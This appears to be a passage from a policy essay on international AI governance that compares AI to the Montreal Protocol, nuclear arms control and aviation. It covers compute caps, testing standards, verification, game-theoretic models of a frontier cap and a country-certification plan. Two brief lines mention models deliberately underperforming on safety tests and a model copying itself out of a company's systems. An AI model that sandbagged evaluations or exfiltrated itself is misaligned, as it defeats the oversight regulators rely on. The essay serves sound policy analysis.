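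Some of these features depend on others. If nobody could measure ozone-depleting chemicals, customs officers could not enforce the trade ban, and countries' annual reports would mean little (Stimson Center, *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*). Wide membership mattered less, since the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone also has 198 parties but doesn't require them to cut anything (IISD, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

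The failures show that no single feature was enough to secure binding cooperation. In 1946 very few countries could hope to build a bomb soon, and inspectors could have tracked uranium, but the bomb had enormous military value and no substitute. Governments can measure carbon dioxide emissions quite well, but people in every country produce them. There are too few cases to tell which features are essential, and CFCs and HFCs hardly count as two separate cases because the same institution regulates both.

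### What could governments measure?

The most promising thing to measure is the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model. Engineers count it in operations, and a government can estimate it from the number of chips in a data centre and how long they ran. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that a chip one developer holds is unavailable to another, which makes computing easier to control than data or algorithms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, finds several proposals that treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium, although chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect.

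Negotiators in Montreal could weight each chemical by the damage a tonne of it does, but a computing operation has no such fixed weight, because developers keep learning to get more out of each one. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Two years after governments capped training at 10²⁶ operations, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the cap was set. To keep the maximum ability the same, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate such improvements by comparing models' test scores with the computing they used, without seeing developers' secret methods.

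Tests measure danger more directly. Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI governance, wants to make specific test results a legal condition for releasing a model, but concedes that the technology changes so fast that such benchmarks are hard to set. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a test to stay under a threshold. And rivals may not want to share their best tests, because the methods could help a competitor improve its models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, but also improves its performance on many tasks.

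### Few gatekeepers, but easy copying

AI has far fewer gatekeepers than climate change. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. China is building its own supply chain, partly in response to American export controls.

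Some of the gatekeepers have asked for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. But DuPont endorsed a phase-out of CFCs only once there was a treaty and it had substitutes to sell, so these statements are weak evidence of what AI companies would accept in a binding agreement.

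AI models are much easier to copy than refrigerants. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, and the best of these open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months. Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Closing a CFC factory ends its supply, but people can keep running a model they have downloaded, and no access sanction can recall it. A limit therefore has to take effect before a developer trains a model or releases its weights. A limit that covers only the leading companies will delay a dangerous capability only until the others catch up.

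### Is there a safe substitute?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists identifiable alternatives, scientific consensus and economic help for developing countries among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Whether AI has identifiable alternatives depends on the danger. A company that worries about biological weapons can block dangerous answers and still sell a useful chatbot. Safety work sometimes also benefits the company that does it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. This method has made models safer and has also made them better products.

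Nobody has a comparable substitute for the most capable models. If the danger is that developers will lose control of a system more capable than they are, a safe version would require a method of control that nobody has yet shown to work. Broad limits would therefore give up some of AI's benefits, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives this as the reason most proposals plan for the limits to end. A cap might speed up the search for a safe version, as limits on CFC-113 sped up the search for other cleaning solvents, but replacing a solvent is a far smaller problem.

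### How quickly would the rules go out of date?

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed requiring a licence for models trained with more than a set number of operations, and gave 10²⁴ as an example. The EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times that figure, and South Korea's is a hundred times. These differences are due to policy as well as technical progress, but writing one number permanently into a treaty still seems risky.

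Large negotiations are slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. If computing efficiency triples every year, then by the end of talks that long, a training run under a fixed computing cap could achieve what took more than 4,000 times as much computing when the talks began. Under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets the parties adjust limits with about six months' notice, efficiency would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 before a new limit took effect.

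To adjust limits this way, governments need advisers whom rivals trust, and AI has the beginnings of such a body. According to Bucknall and colleagues, 30 countries, including the United States and China, worked with the EU and the UN on an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024. The UN General Assembly has since decided to set up an independent scientific panel on AI (World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). The ozone panels were also only advisory, but they had binding limits to review.

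### Can military AI be left out?

Trager and colleagues want governments to regulate civilian AI first, as they did with aircraft. They argue that companies do most of the advanced work and that arms control is slow and often fails. By their figures, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. They hope that inspection methods developed for civilian AI could later help with military AI.

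A military exemption would do little harm to a testing standard for, say, medical software, since patients would still benefit if the army ignored it. But it could ruin a cap on frontier training, because a government could move the same chips and engineers into a military programme and continue training there. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell civilian from military models than airliners from bombers, because the same model can write business software and plan a cyberattack. AI that nobody could control or contain would be dangerous whoever owned it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) distinguishes civilian from military AI, but identifies the lack of red lines, especially against such uncontrollable AI, as the main gap in global governance.

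Governments may find it easier to single out narrow military uses of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little, since neither had an obvious interest in letting a machine make that decision.

### Different parts of AI have different precedents

Much of the argument over whether AI resembles aviation or the atomic bomb comes from treating AI governance as one problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems behave in strategic situations, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and standard-setting to coordination games. It matches the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, but otherwise protects itself.

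| Part of AI governance | Kind of problem | Closest precedent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for AI agents | Coordination | Internet protocols | A compatible agent can still be unsafe |
| Incident reporting | Collaboration at low cost | Nuclear accident warnings and aviation | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Testing standards | Coordination on methods, collaboration on oversight | Aviation safety | No international audits |
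| Cap on frontier development | Collaboration | Arms control, or ozone before substitutes | No substitute, and high military value |

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, often by dealing with other programs. An agent with a private message format can't communicate with other agents, so developers have the same reason to adopt a popular protocol as network operators have to use BGP. But BGP spread without protection against false routes, and engineers have spent well over a decade adding it. Developers could repeat the mistake if they settle how agents connect before they settle how an agent proves whom it acts for. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), which draws lessons from four older industries, warns that it may soon be too late for common frameworks because separate approaches are becoming established.

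The hard part of incident reporting is deciding what to report. The World Internet Conference cites OECD data showing that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Existing databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so some of the increase may reflect greater press interest. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI failures often lack the clear boundaries of a reactor accident. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but did not then improve itself, regulators would have to decide how serious that was.

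As with aviation safety, governments have a reason to share AI testing standards but also a reason not to enforce them. Laboratories benefit from using the same methods because they can then compare results. But a government that delays a national champion's product because of a bad result suffers a loss that rival governments don't. Foreign inspectors or the threat of losing a market would give it a reason to delay the product anyway.

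### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of joint safety research for risks that might deter rivals from cooperating. Working together could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judged verification methods and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations or shared infrastructure such as computing clusters.

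Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can also be safe if it only confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing a training run used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A government that helps design a verification system could still build in a hidden flaw and use it to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying people to find faults.

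They reached these judgements by reasoning about each area, without data on how joint projects had turned out. Some evidence from the Cold War supports them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Hatz describes research finding that more complex nuclear safety technology required much closer cooperation and more trust, which suggests that sharing the inner workings of a frontier model would be difficult.

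### A cap between two states

A cap on frontier development is the hardest part because each state may gain by breaking it alone. The first row below repeats the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In the other rows, a violator can lose access to chips or markets worth 2, or leaders fear losing control of an AI system, which would lower each state's payoff by 20. Inspectors catch every violation. The figures show one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

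| Situation | Keep, if the other keeps | Break, if the other keeps | Keep, if the other breaks | Break, if the other breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction or fear | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both break the cap |
| Each state sanctions the other only while keeping the cap itself | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Each keeps the cap if it expects the other to |
| Outside suppliers sanction every violator | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both keep the cap |
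| Both fear a 10% risk, whether one state or both break the cap | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Each keeps the cap if it expects the other to |
| Both fear a 10% risk from each violator | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Both keep the cap |
| Both fear a 2% risk from each violator | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Both break the cap |

An access sanction can therefore produce the same restraint as shared fear, even between governments that are not afraid. It works best when outsiders impose it, because each state then does better by keeping the cap even if it expects the other to cheat. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have important roles in the chip supply chain, but they depend on American protection and would find it very hard to cut off American companies. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten, but it could offer to relax those restrictions. If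 access is worth 2 to China, keeping the cap is worth 5 and breaking it alone is worth 4. However, the extra chips would also make a secret training run easier.

In several recent models, governments' choices depend partly on how much they fear catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models each government as weighing a better chance of winning the race against a higher risk of catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the key variable is the harm from losing control, and a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if that harm is severe enough. The paper also finds signs that people increasingly see the harm as severe.

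The more a state could gain by cheating, the more fear it takes to deter it. In the table, the gain is 1 and the loss is 20, so a government keeps to the cap only if it puts the added risk above 5% (1 ÷ 20). If breaking the cap brought a lasting lead worth 10, the risk would have to exceed 50%. Even with that lead on offer, a government that put the loss at 1,000 would keep to the cap if it put the risk above 1%. Both governments must also be afraid, because with the table's values, one that puts the risk at 2% will break the cap however frightened the other is.

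Alarm about a vague danger may not help cooperation much. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the catastrophic threshold was, even if they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows where the threshold is for AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that risk rises most steeply just past the level that safety research can handle, then more slowly. If so, fear would restrain developers most when they first passed that level, and less once they had gone well beyond it.

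A sanction also has to arrive in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a cheater whose late breakout nobody can reverse or punish afterwards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a proposal in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. That would work much faster than a Security Council vote, but each government would have to let a rival switch off its data centres, perhaps during an unrelated dispute.

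### The plan to certify countries

Trager and colleagues' plan is the most detailed proposal that copies the civil precedents. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, much as the FAA does in aviation. To qualify, a country would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for large models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

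Certified countries would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Suppose a company in an uncertified country trains a model, and a company in a certified country builds it into medical software. Other certified countries would refuse to import the software. Trager and colleagues think international trade law would allow this because it has exceptions for safety and national security.

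One version of the plan would make imposing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but this version would make enforcement automatic. A government that wanted to spare a violator would have to get the rules changed or risk losing its own certificate.

The import ban would be hard to apply to AI because finished software may show no trace of the model that helped write it. A laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol left electronics made using CFCs out of their trade ban for a similar reason. An AI ban would be more workable if it covered only access to the models, which the EU can already order off its market.

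The plan also needs the largest markets to take part. Trager and colleagues concede that if one of them left, others might follow. They also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation, and that some governments might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. They would therefore let national regulators inspect their own companies. That protects secrets, but China would then have to trust an American agency's account of American companies, and vice versa.

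To show that such systems work, the plan cites a fall in airline accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft explain much of the fall. The plan also cites the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that market pressure changes laws, but it doesn't show how much less money criminals launder.

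*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews this plan alongside others and reports that some researchers consider any new agreement or institution infeasible in the near future and would rather strengthen the existing mix of UN bodies, standards organizations and summits. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the UN, while Trager and colleagues leave open whether their organization should belong to the UN or be independent like ICANN. Starting with a smaller group of like-minded countries would be quicker, but the countries left out would have less reason to accept its standards.

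### Borrowing a mechanism without the institution

Many critics doubt that these precedents, especially the nuclear one, offer much guidance for governing AI. Hatz summarizes their case. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is harder to detect than a reactor, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. People also disagree about AI's dangers, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

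Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful even if it isn't a model to copy. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show governments what won't work. Much of the research on an "IAEA for AI" is useful in this last way, because it explains why inspectors could not simply count software as they count nuclear material. Many of the studies Hatz reviewed recommend combining functions from several institutions instead of reproducing one.

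Schwab suggests that AI negotiators borrow the Montreal Protocol's measurable thresholds and its penalties for staying out. Each mechanism worked under particular conditions, however. The ban on trade with countries that stayed out was credible partly because it protected American manufacturers, so an AI version would need companies that gained from enforcing it. The IAEA's scale for nuclear accidents is easier to borrow. It gives governments a common vocabulary, so they don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. AI regulators could agree on a similar scale without giving anyone the power to inspect.

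Hatz describes research arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An AI cap that froze each country's existing stock of chips would lock in the American lead, since the United States has more chips than China. A single ceiling on the size of training runs would let China reach the same limit as the United States, which should make the ceiling easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington.
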